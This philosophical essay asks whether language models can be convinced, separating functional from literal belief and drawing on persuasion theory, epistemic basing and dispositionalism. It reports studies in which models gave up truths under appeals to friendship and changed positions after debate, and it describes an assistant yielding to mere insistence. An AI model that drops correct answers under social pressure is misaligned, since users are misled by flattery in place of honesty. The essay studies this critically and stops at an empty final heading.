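# Can a system without beliefs be convinced? Functional and literal belief in language models

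## The argument that a system without beliefs cannot be convinced

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to text, and many can also search the web, make bookings and run programs. When people argue with these models, the models often change their answers. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to describe such a change. A person who drops an opinion after hearing a good argument has been convinced, which ordinarily means that the person now believes something new. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, so it isn't obvious that they can be convinced in this sense.

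Conversation does change what language models say and how they choose to act. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) opened conversations with a falsehood such as "the Earth is flat", let the model reject it, and then pressed with appeals to friendship and general doubts about what a model can know. For every model they tested, including flagship models of February 2026, they found a line of conversation that led it to give up a truth it had at first defended, though some of the newer models held out longer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 debate moral and safety questions with another model. Afterward, its stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%.

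A short argument leads to the conclusion that none of this amounts to being convinced:

1. To be convinced of something is to come to believe it because of the considerations offered.
2. A language model has no beliefs.
3. So a language model cannot be convinced.

The premises do not quite entail the conclusion, because a creature with no beliefs could acquire its first one by being convinced of something. Premise 2 therefore has to mean that a language model is not the kind of thing that has beliefs, at any time or in any conversation. The conclusion then follows, and anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

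The conclusion depends on only half of premise 1, the requirement that a convinced person ends up with a belief. The other half, "because of the considerations offered", excludes people who get a new belief from a blow to the head. That half is important for distinguishing one kind of change from another, but objecting to it alone doesn't undermine the conclusion.

### Propositions and attitudes

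In this debate, "belief" has its standard meaning among philosophers of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* defines it as, roughly, the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. A belief need not involve reflection or strong feeling. Ordinary adults believe that they have heads, for example, though they hardly ever think about it.

People believe propositions. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "The museum is closed on Mondays" and its German translation express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to it. The guard believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, a tourist fears that it is, and a schoolchild hopes that it is. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes, and a report of one has the form "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is the proposition.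 According to premise 1, to convince someone is to get that person to believe a proposition by giving reasons.

Because belief in this sense requires so little, premise 2 is a stronger claim than it may sound. It would be false if a model took Paris to be in France, in whatever way the guard takes the museum to be closed, even if the model had no deep convictions or considered view on abortion.

### How a language model produces an answer

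*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey for philosophers, describes how language models work. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network combines the tokens layer by layer according to its weights and produces a probability for each possible next token. After "To be or not to", the token "be" might get the highest probability. The system picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A one-paragraph reply takes a few hundred rounds.

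Training sets the weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over text, often trillions of words, and gradually adjust the weights to improve its next-token predictions. In posttraining, they adjust the weights further using examples of good conversation and human judgements of the model's replies. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic's *Glossary* explains that people rank two or more texts, and the training then favours output that resembles the higher-ranked ones.

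A conversation normally doesn't change a model's weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, and users then interact with the frozen model for months. The text in the context window does change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this window as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response. Each user message and each reply is added to it, and according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, every turn sends the entire window through the model again. The window can be very large (up to a million tokens in current flagship Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*), but a new conversation starts without the text of the old one. When a chatbot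 seems to remember something from Tuesday on Thursday, software has put a written note from Tuesday into Thursday's conversation.

If a model gives one answer at the start of an argument and the opposite answer at the end, the same weights have processed two different texts. The systems that most people argue with do not adjust their own weights, but some research models can. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about one such model, which the researchers tested by giving it a broken version of itself to repair.

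### The museum example

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant built on a language model to plan a Monday in an unfamiliar city. The assistant says that the museum is closed on Mondays and fills the day with a market and a walk along the river. Here "says" means only that the words appear on the screen. Later the assistant says that the museum is open on Mondays, schedules a visit for ten o'clock and drops the market. The change could have come about in any of four ways.

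- **(a)** The traveller pastes in the museum's own notice, which announces Monday opening.
- **(b)** The traveller has no evidence and merely insists, more and more irritably, that the museum is open.
- **(c)** The traveller asks the assistant to pretend that the museum opens on Mondays and to plan accordingly.
- **(d)** Nobody argues with the assistant at all. Between the traveller's first conversation and the next, the developer retrains the weights on text that gives the new opening hours.

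The last message and the revised plan could each be word for word the same across all four versions. Even version (c) need not include a telltale phrase like "in this scenario". Sokol and colleagues told their models not to treat the false claims as hypothetical, and did not count replies that were openly hypothetical or accommodating, but they concede that some of the remaining replies may have been pretence with no sign of it in the text.

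If the assistant were a human travel agent, most people would easily describe the versions differently. The agent who reads the notice is convinced. The agent who gives way to a bad-tempered client may still believe that the doors will be locked, and the one who plays along with a pretence certainly may. Version (d) has no close human counterpart. The nearest is perhaps someone who wakes up with a new opinion without having been given any reason for it, and that person has not been convinced either.

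If the argument is right, part of this sorting no longer applies to the assistant, because a language model without beliefs is no more convinced in version (a) than in version (b). The difference between the versions still matters to anyone who wants to visit the museum, since a notice from the museum is a good guide to its opening hours and a traveller's irritation is not. Someone who accepts the argument can still describe this difference, but needs a word other than "convinced".

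The versions also differ in how long the change lasts. In (a), (b) and (c) the weights don't change, so a second traveller who asks the same question the next day gets the old answer, "closed on Mondays", unless a search turns up the notice. In (d) everyone gets the new answer from the first message.

### Why a changed answer refutes neither premise

One possible reply to the argument is that being convinced is nothing more than the change we can see in the conversation. The assistant said one thing, the traveller showed it the notice, and the assistant then said something different and replanned the whole day accordingly.

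But many things change their output when their input changes. Someone who opens a window in January can make a thermostat turn the heating on, but few people would say they had convinced it that the room was cold. To refute premise 1, a critic needs a case in which someone is convinced but has no belief. The assistant's new answer is such a case only if the assistant was convinced, which the argument denies. To refute premise 2, the critic must show that the assistant has a belief. The new answer shows this only if it expresses what the assistant believes, which is also in dispute.

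One could object that the thermostat is too crude a comparison, because it responds to one quantity in one way, while the assistant responds to what the notice means and works out what follows for the market and the walk. The difference is real, and on some accounts of belief it is a large part of what matters. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry treats acting as though a proposition were true as good evidence that someone believes it, then asks whether a general disposition to act that way is the belief itself or only an outward sign of it. A single changed answer doesn't address that question, which is about a whole pattern of actual and possible acts.

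Even a rich pattern of responses can be produced in an unusual way. Millière and Buckner recall a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block about a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Such a machine could respond to an argument with "you're right, the museum is open" as smoothly as anyone. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't work this way, since they produce text that is nowhere in their training data and their capacity to memorise is limited. But one can't tell this from the changed answer alone.

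The answer may also change by chance. The choice of each token usually involves some randomness, and according to Anthropic's glossary, identical inputs may produce different outputs even when the randomness setting is zero. A traveller who sees the answer change once therefore cannot be sure that the notice caused the change.

The same facts do not support the other side. The assistant caves in to mere insistence in version (b), but this does not prove that it never had a belief, because people cave in too. Sokol and colleagues did not put human subjects through the same script, and they note that humans may humour someone without giving up what they think. They conclude only that the truths they tested did not get the protection that a person's most basic beliefs are supposed to get, and they say they need not settle whether models have beliefs.

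### Three possible replies

One reply is to **deny premise 1** and hold that being convinced does not require belief. Perhaps it is enough that an argument changes what someone is prepared to assert, infer and act on. Philosophers have made a similar move in the debate over whether language models can reason. On some demanding accounts, reasoning means revising one's beliefs or intentions in light of others that one holds as reasons, and Millière and Buckner observe that if models have no such attitudes, it follows that they cannot reason. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject those accounts, partly because they would also exclude much unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of animals. Someone could likewise reject the belief requirement for being convinced. But the looser requirement would still need to exclude cases like version (b), where the assistant gives way to insistence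 and also changes what it asserts and acts on.

Another response is to **deny premise 2**. Millière and Buckner report a wide range of opinion on it. At the sceptical end is the view that crediting a language model with beliefs is a category error that comes from treating it as human. At the other end they place the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who start from the fact that people constantly and literally describe models as answering questions. They argue that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so a good reason to say that a model answers is also a good reason to say that it believes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) discuss recent arguments that models cannot have beliefs, and find that two prominent methods of detecting beliefs inside a model fail in very basic ways. A defender of the argument therefore cannot take premise 2 for granted. But even if premise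 2 is false, it does not follow that models can be convinced. A model might hold beliefs that it got from training and acquire none from conversation, in which case version (d) would change its beliefs and version (a) would not.

The remaining reply is that "belief" changes meaning between the premises. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic dialogue by Jessica on a statistics blog, shows how easily this happens. A speaker uses "beliefs" for the probabilities that language models report, which is normal usage in decision theory. The audience protests that people can believe things, whereas models are just patterns of activation, and rejects every substitute the speaker offers, even "states". In the comments, one reader objects that the word "implies a sort of consciousness that computers do not have". Another replies that it is unclear what people mean by human beliefs either.

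"Belief" can have two senses in this argument. A *functional belief* is a state that plays the role of a belief in inference and action, whether or not that is enough to make it a belief in the ordinary sense. A *literal belief* is a state that satisfies the ordinary concept of belief, whatever the correct account of that concept is. Premise 1 seems plausible if it requires only functional belief, since it would be odd to say that someone is convinced the museum is open if they neither plan nor reason as if it were. Premise 2 seems most plausible if it denies only literal belief, especially if literal belief requires consciousness. But if the two premises use "belief" in these different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

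Much research on language models uses the word "belief" in a third, less demanding sense. Geng and colleagues measure a model's beliefs by the answers it gives and the actions it chooses, and note in a footnote that these may not match whatever it believes internally. In this sense, the assistant's belief about the museum changes in all four versions because its answer changes.

A defender of the argument can avoid the charge by meaning literal belief in both premises. This makes the argument valid again, but the defender must then give reasons to think that being convinced requires literal belief and that language models have no literal beliefs. Saying that the models are "just patterns of activation" is not enough on its own to support the second claim, because a reductive description of a brain would be much the same.

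## What it takes to persuade or convince someone

Premise 1 is that nobody is convinced of anything without coming to believe it. Definitions of persuasion from psychology, philosophy and logic differ over whether the hearer must end up with a belief.

### O'Keefe's five conditions

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe defines persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state by communicating with them, while they have some freedom in how they respond. McKenna (2025) treats this definition as representative in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*.

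O'Keefe found these conditions by asking what uncontroversial cases of persuasion have in common, and Worthington, in *What is Persuasion?*, illustrates each one. The persuader has to succeed, since "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense. The persuader also has to intend the result, which is why we add "accidentally" when someone persuades a friend without meaning to. The persuader has to communicate, so pushing a roommate down the stairs to get the kitchen cleaned doesn't count. The other person's mental state has to change, even if the persuader only cares about the kitchen. Finally, the other person needs some freedom. A student who steals a textbook hasn't persuaded its owner to lend it, and a student who gets it by threatening eviction is a borderline case.

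The conditions of success, intention and communication describe what a persuader does, but people can be convinced without a persuader. A passenger who reads a timetable may become convinced that the last train has gone, though nobody set out to persuade them. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) separates an act of persuasion from an act that merely has the effect of persuading. Premise 1 is about the effect, so the relevant conditions are the hearer's mental state and freedom.

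O'Keefe's condition on the mental state does not mention belief. McKenna notes that philosophers usually take persuasion to aim at beliefs and perhaps intentions, while psychologists speak of attitudes, meaning general evaluations of things such as a car, a person or a policy. In the psychologists' sense, an advertisement that makes someone fonder of a car has persuaded them, even if it tells them nothing about the car and they form no new belief. But premise 1 is about being convinced *of* something, and what people are convinced of is a proposition. The wider sense would do little to show that language models can be persuaded anyway, since anyone who denies that they have beliefs will probably deny that they have likes and dislikes.

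McKenna offers no theory of freedom, but uses the freedom condition to separate persuasion from coercion, indoctrination and manipulation. The condition makes more sense as a requirement that the change go through the hearer's own assessment of what they hear. It can't mean that hearers choose what to believe, because someone who has followed a proof that there is no largest prime number has clearly been convinced, yet can't simply decide to go on doubting it.

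Philosophers tend to define persuasion in terms of belief. Melchior (2024), in *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, says that A persuades B of a proposition by saying something if and only if A says it and B believes the proposition because of it. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* quotes the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who also require the person to come to believe something, and to do so through the merit of another person's reasons. Melchior adds that persuading someone differs from winning the argument, since A may answer all of B's objections well without persuading B.

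### Kant on conviction and persuasion

Immanuel Kant distinguished conviction (*Überzeugung*) from persuasion (*Überredung*) in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. For Kant, both are ways of taking something to be true, so a persuaded person does more than merely agree. In conviction, the ground for the judgement is objectively sufficient, meaning that it holds for anyone who can reason. In persuasion, the ground lies only in the particular person, who mistakes it for an objective one. A gambler who is sure that the next card will be red because red feels due is persuaded, though the gambler may be as certain as someone who has counted the cards.

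Conviction and persuasion can feel the same, so Kant proposed testing one's grounds by presenting them to other people and seeing whether they have the same effect on those people's reason. *Some Remarks about the Difference between Überzeugung and Überredung* (2023) examines why Kant thought other people were necessary for drawing the distinction.

Scholars disagree about where persuasion belongs among Kant's categories of opinion, belief and knowledge. Gava, in *Kant on Conviction and Persuasion*, argues that it doesn't belong among them, because "persuasion" refers to a mistake that people can make in more than one category. Someone who misjudges the evidence and concludes that a claim is fairly probable is persuaded, even though the opinion is only tentative. On this reading too, the persuaded person takes something to be true, so Kant's account doesn't support dropping the belief requirement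 from premise 1.

Kant also requires that the grounds be good. Premise 1 doesn't require this, and ordinary usage doesn't seem to either, since people say that a bad argument convinced them. In the sense relevant to premise 1, *conviction* is a change of belief based on the reasons offered, whether good or bad.

### Believing something for the reasons offered

In philosophy, the basing relation is the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. A person can have good reasons for a belief without basing the belief on them. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye imagines two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and believe they will get an A. Anna believes this because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. They have equally good evidence, but only Anna's belief is based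 on it.

Someone can also form a belief after hearing reasons, and even because she heard them, without being persuaded by them. In an example from Mitchell and Douglas, a caller tells a friend that her old phone is insecure and that she should buy a new one. The friend doesn't care about privacy, but while listening she notices how poor the sound is and decides that she would be better off with a new phone. Listening to the caller's reasons led her to change her mind, but she didn't change it for any of those reasons.

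Suppose Nora wants Omar to believe that tomorrow's ferry won't sail. She could show him the gale warning. She could also try one of these methods:

- **A pill.** Nora slips Omar a drug that makes him believe the ferry won't sail. There is now a reason why Omar has the belief, but Omar has no reason for it. Sylvan, in *Epistemic Reasons II*, makes the same point with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head, and contrasts her with Bobby, who expects to meet an old friend because a fortune cookie said so. Bobby's reason is terrible, but it is his.
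- **Hypnosis.** Nora talks Omar into a trance and tells him that the ferry won't sail. She has communicated, intended the result and succeeded. But her words didn't work by giving Omar anything that counts in favour of the proposition. Mitchell and Douglas think it plausible that hypnosis isn't persuasion at all.
- **A threat.** Nora says that she will get Omar sacked unless he agrees with her. This does give Omar a reason, but it is a reason to agree and has no bearing on whether the ferry will sail. Mitchell and Douglas exclude threats and bribes from rational persuasion on this ground. A threat is also a poor way to produce belief. Omar will probably say that the ferry is cancelled and go on thinking that it isn't.

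The pill and the hypnosis produce a belief that isn't based on reasons, while the threat probably produces no belief.

It is harder to say what basing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports that most analyses are causal, meaning that the reason has to cause the belief or keep it in place. But a cause of a belief is not always a reason for it. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills hot tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his reason for it.

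Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which rules out the Sylvia case. But it also means that someone who infers B from A, and then C from B, does not base their belief in C on their belief in A. John Turri requires the causation to manifest a cognitive trait, such as a habit of trusting one's eyes or of drawing a certain kind of inference. Sylvan objects that a person can have such a habit, know it is a bad one, and see no connection between the consideration and the belief it triggers. Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. This deals with the Sylvia case, but Sylvan thinks older theories with such a requirement ask believers to have the concept of a reason, and a similar objection applies to Ye's. A small child who hears barking and concludes that there is a dog outside may not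 have that concept.

On the dispositional account, which Bondy (2017) describes in *Epistemic basing relation*, someone's belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. To test this, Nora can tell Omar that she misread the forecast and there is no gale warning. If Omar stays just as sure that the ferry won't sail, his belief probably wasn't based on the warning. But the test can go wrong. Omar's belief may have been based on both the warning and a second reason that was sufficient by itself. Or he may have forgotten his original reason, as most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia.

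A person's own account of their reasons can also mislead. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes that a client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds and understands a complicated, correct argument for the client's innocence, but still holds the belief only out of faith in the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument still gave the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the belief doesn't depend on the argument. On either view, the lawyer could present an excellent argument in court and would have believed the client was innocent without it.

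### Agreement without belief

In experiments, social psychologists have found a gap between agreement and belief. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, looks back on a study in which seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that went against their own views and then wrote essays on the subject. Some students were strongly encouraged to support the message and promised an attractive reward, while others had much more freedom to choose. The students under pressure wrote the most essays that agreed with the message, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the students with more freedom had changed their attitudes more.

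Kelman distinguished three processes by which people accept influence. In *compliance*, they accept it to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In *identification*, they accept it to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, for example by adopting the opinions of someone they admire. In *internalisation*, they accept it because it fits their own values. Kelman predicted that people would express an opinion adopted through compliance only when the person with power could observe them, and one adopted through identification only when reminded of the relationship, even if unobserved. They would express an internalised opinion without either condition.

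To test this, Kelman played Black college freshmen one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that the speaker wouldn't see but that reminded students of the speaker, and one that did neither. The powerful speaker's effect depended on the speaker seeing the answers and the attractive speaker's effect depended on students being reminded of the speaker, as predicted, while the credible speaker's effect depended on neither.

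Internalisation comes closest to conviction, but they are not the same. An opinion can persist when nobody is watching and still rest on something other than the reasons the speaker gave, as a belief produced by the pill would. Identification can also change what people really believe. Kelman introduced it partly because of religious converts, whose beliefs had changed but still depended on support from other people.

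Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, describes the same gap in recorded consultations at a Norwegian hospital. A cancer patient preferred one drug because she feared that the other would cause incapacitating numbness. The doctor explained how to avoid severe numbness, and the patient said that she now felt the other drug was best. Another patient, awaiting a kidney stone operation, dreaded the needle for a spinal block and wanted general anaesthesia. The doctor argued at length for the spinal block, and the patient hesitantly consented, apparently without changing his mind. Fleisje says that the doctor convinced the first patient and only *persuaded* the second, but admits that we can't be certain the first patient's preferences had changed. Few other writers use "persuade" this way (for Melchior the second patient might not count as persuaded at all), but everyone needs some way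 to describe the difference.

Experiments on persuasion face this problem too. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before, during and after the conversation. The measure of persuasion is

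(rating after − rating before) × *s*,

where *s* is 1 if GPT-5 argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against. People moved further in GPT-5's direction than a control group who had talked about something else, so the arguments, and not just the chatting, made a difference. The repeated ratings also show that many participants barely moved, while others shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. But a rating can't distinguish someone who weighed GPT-5's reasons from someone who liked its tone, or who wanted to be agreeable.

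### Persuasion as a change in public commitments

Some logicians deliberately leave belief out of their models of dialogue. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin described formal dialogues in which each speaker has a commitment store, a running list of the statements the speaker is publicly committed to. Speakers add a statement to their list by asserting it and remove it by withdrawing it. Hamblin called the store a "persona of beliefs" and stressed that it need not match what the speaker believes.

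Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed this idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They distinguished persuasion dialogues, which start from a conflict of opinion, from other kinds such as negotiation and inquiry. In a persuasion dialogue, someone who asserts a statement has to defend it if asked. Someone who only concedes a statement doesn't have to defend it, but must let the other side use it as a premise. A speaker succeeds by getting the other side to concede the disputed thesis.

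Nora and Omar's disagreement might go as follows under simplified rules of this kind. F is the proposition that the ferry won't sail tomorrow, G that there is a gale warning, and R that the ferry company's rules forbid sailing under a gale warning. "G → F" means that if there is a gale warning, the ferry won't sail.

| Move | Nora's store | Omar's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nora asserts F. | F | empty |
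| 2. Omar asks why. | F | empty |
| 3. Nora offers G and G → F. | F, G, G → F | empty |
| 4. Omar concedes G but questions G → F. | F, G, G → F | G |
| 5. Nora offers R in support of G → F. | F, G, G → F, R | G |
| 6. Omar concedes R and G → F. | F, G, G → F, R | G, R, G → F |
| 7. Omar concedes F. | F, G, G → F, R | G, R, G → F, F |

Nora has won at move 7. In Hamblin's version, a statement also enters the hearer's commitment store unless the hearer objects to it or questions it. If Omar had done neither after Nora's opening assertion, he would have been committed to F immediately and lost then.

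The table is meant to look the same whether Omar cancelled his ticket after the conversation or only wanted to get off the phone and turned up at the harbour the next morning. Anyone can check what Omar has conceded, even though nobody can inspect his beliefs, and the public record is enough to judge whether Nora argued fairly.

A computer program can also keep a commitment store, whether or not it believes anything. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave language models a "belief box", a list of statements in the prompt, each with a strength from 1 to 5. The models debated and then reassessed the strengths. The researchers write that the box gives a model "something resembling" beliefs, and describe it as a record of the model's commitments.

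If persuasion is what Walton and Krabbe say it is, then premise 1 is false of persuasion, and language models can be persuaded. But the same doesn't follow for being convinced. It makes sense to say that Omar conceded the point without being convinced, but it is very odd to say that he was convinced the ferry wouldn't sail and didn't believe it. If he later admits that he never believed it, we would naturally say that Nora hadn't convinced him after all. Formal dialogues describe something real and useful that happens in arguments, but it can happen without anyone being convinced.

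### What the Tortoise refused to accept

At move 7, Omar had already conceded G and G → F, but he could still have refused to concede F. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (*Mind*, 1895) is about a character who does this.

The Tortoise accepts two premises from geometry: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He doesn't yet accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this, has Achilles write it down as another premise, and still doesn't accept the conclusion. So Achilles needs another statement, that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Months later, Achilles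 is still adding premises.

On a common reading, Achilles's mistake is to treat a rule of inference as one more premise. However many premises a hearer accepts, the hearer still has to infer the conclusion from them. An argument can therefore persuade only a hearer who is already disposed to draw inferences. Turri's account of basing allows for this disposition, since he counts a habit of drawing inferences as a cognitive trait. In Ye's account, the belief that a reason supports a conclusion has to be read as a cause, because if it were just another premise, the Tortoise could accept it and still not draw the conclusion.

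Hearers also need to accept the premises. Melchior argues that a hearer can rationally believe a conclusion because of an argument only if they believe its premises, at least after hearing them. For example, someone who doubts that a fuel gauge works can't rationally be persuaded that it does by an argument that uses the gauge's readings as premises. This requirement doesn't rule out a creature that gets its first beliefs from an argument, because a hearer can take premises on trust. But the creature would have to come to believe the premises and the conclusion together, and already be able to make inferences.

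A system can be disposed to infer without having beliefs. A pocket calculator gets from "2 + 2" to "4" every time, but few people would say it believes that 2 + 2 is 4. A machine could therefore meet Carroll's condition and still not be something that can be convinced. A language model's disposition to infer must ultimately come from training, because a conversation only adds more text.

### Influence, concession and conviction

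These accounts describe three effects an argument can have. *Influence* is any change in a system's output caused by what someone says to it. *Concession* is a change in the position a speaker is publicly committed to. *Conviction* is a change of belief based on the reasons offered, and is the only one of the three that requires belief.

An ordinary **thermostat** doesn't meet even the standard for influence, because it responds to temperature and not to what people say. A voice-controlled thermostat meets that standard when it turns the heating down on command. But it has no position to give up, and explaining to it why 24 degrees is wasteful will have no effect unless the explanation contains a command.

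A **chess engine** is a harder case. Suppose an engine rates White's position as winning, but the rating drops when a player enters a strong reply for Black that the engine had overlooked. The player has influenced the engine with a move that bears on whether White is winning. Whether the engine has conceded anything depends on whether people have agreed to treat its ratings as commitments in a dialogue, which they could easily do. The engine has been convinced only if the rating is, or expresses, a belief about the position, and on some accounts of belief it might.

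A hired advocate can concede without being convinced. When the other side produces a video, the advocate concedes that the client was at the scene, but may have known this for weeks. The other side's case may also convince the advocate that the client is lying, even though the advocate goes on arguing for the client as before. A person can therefore be convinced without conceding anything or showing any other sign of it.

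A defence lawyer argues that a witness is mistaken because the street was too dark for anyone to recognise a face. A juror who comes to believe this for that reason has been convinced. A second juror might say she agrees just so she can go home, which is only a concession. A third might believe the witness is mistaken because the lawyer has a pleasant voice. His belief has changed, but not because of the reasons offered, so he hasn't been convinced either.

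Being convinced requires both having beliefs and responding to the reasons offered, good or bad. These are separate requirements. The second juror certainly has beliefs but doesn't respond to the merits of what is presented, while the chess engine does respond to the merits but may have no beliefs.

Premise 1 is true of conviction, but it doesn't settle what kind of belief conviction requires. Most accounts of basing involve only causes, dispositions and habits of inference, all of which a functional belief could have. An older account by Paul Moser, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, further requires the believer to be directly aware, at some point, that the evidence supports the belief, in the way that someone can be aware of being thirsty before putting it into words. If this awareness has to be conscious, then on Moser's account a system without consciousness could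 not be convinced, however well its functional beliefs followed the evidence.

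## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Being convinced of something requires believing it, so whether a language model can be convinced depends partly on what belief is. According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and, on some versions, feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. Salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, a sleeping guard can believe that the museum is closed on Mondays, because he would say so if woken and asked, and would be surprised to find a queue at the door that day.

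### From Ryle to Schwitzgebel

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle described someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person tells others that the ice is thin, objects when they deny it, draws conclusions from it, and is "prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Ryle was attacking the idea of the mind as a ghost that operates the body from inside. In his view, the belief is the whole tendency to do these things, including the wary skating, rather than a hidden cause of them.

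Traditional dispositionalists focused on outward behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard objections to their accounts. The first is that people with the same belief can behave differently if their desires or other beliefs differ. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think that umbrellas help. A definition of the belief therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires, which is a problem for attempts to define belief by behaviour alone. The second objection is that some beliefs have little effect on outward behaviour. For example, a Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had strong reason to keep quiet about it.

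The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, avoids both objections by giving up the attempt to define belief without mentioning other mental states, and by counting inner dispositions as well as outward ones. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge, which involves three kinds of disposition:

- **Behavioural** dispositions, such as saying that there is beer in the fridge, going there when one wants a beer, and offering one to a thirsty guest.
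- **Cognitive** dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.
- **Phenomenal** dispositions, which are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the fridge turns out to contain no beer.

Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its *dispositional stereotype*. Someone has the belief if they match the stereotype closely enough, in the respects that matter in context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even silently assenting to a sentence isn't enough, since people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand.

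He compares beliefs with personality traits. A hot-tempered person gets angry at small provocations and is slow to cool off after a fight. Being hot-tempered is just having enough tendencies of this kind, with no separate thing behind them.

### All else equal

These dispositions hold only if all else is equal. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and not offer any to his guest because he is stingy. If speaking would set off a bomb, he won't even mention the beer. Neither case gives us reason to doubt that he has the belief, so Schwitzgebel calls these departures from the stereotype *excused*. But if Joe denied having beer when he understood the question, had no wish to lie and was under no pressure, we would naturally conclude that he didn't know the beer was there.

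Schwitzgebel thinks it takes judgement to decide which departures are excused, even with a rule to apply. The rule he considers excuses a departure if it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances. Joe's is, because he will talk about his beer again once the bomb is gone. But Schwitzgebel thinks this rule only spells out what "all else equal" already meant. We use the same kind of judgement when we say that Los Angeles traffic slows down around five on weekdays and don't take it back because of a public holiday.

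A critic could complain that the clause makes the account too easy to defend, since one could always find some excuse for a missing disposition. But the idea of a narrow range of circumstances suggests a test. If someone's departure from the stereotype is excused, the rest of the pattern should still be there, and the missing disposition should return when the special circumstances end.

### In-between believing

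Some people match only part of a stereotype, with no excuse for failing to match the rest. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses words such as *anarquista* as masculine when the anarchist is a man. If one of these words came to mind, she would reject the generalisation, but usually none does.

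His other main example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch, she sincerely denies it and condemns a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter takes drugs. Yet she feels afraid and suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes.

Geraldine is quite sure in some situations that her son smokes marijuana and quite sure in others that he doesn't, so it would be wrong to say that she is 60% confident that he does. Schwitzgebel holds that she is in between believing it and not believing it, and that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further question about what she *really* believes. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) criticizes this account and identifies its handling of such cases as Schwitzgebel's main argument for it.

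People's actions can also conflict with what they say. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they weren't. He counts them as in-between believers too. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), he argues that fully believing a proposition requires acting accordingly as well as endorsing it in thought and speech. By this standard, an assistant that says the museum is closed on Mondays but puts it in Monday's plan doesn't fully match the stereotype, however confidently it says so.

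### Superficialism and its defences

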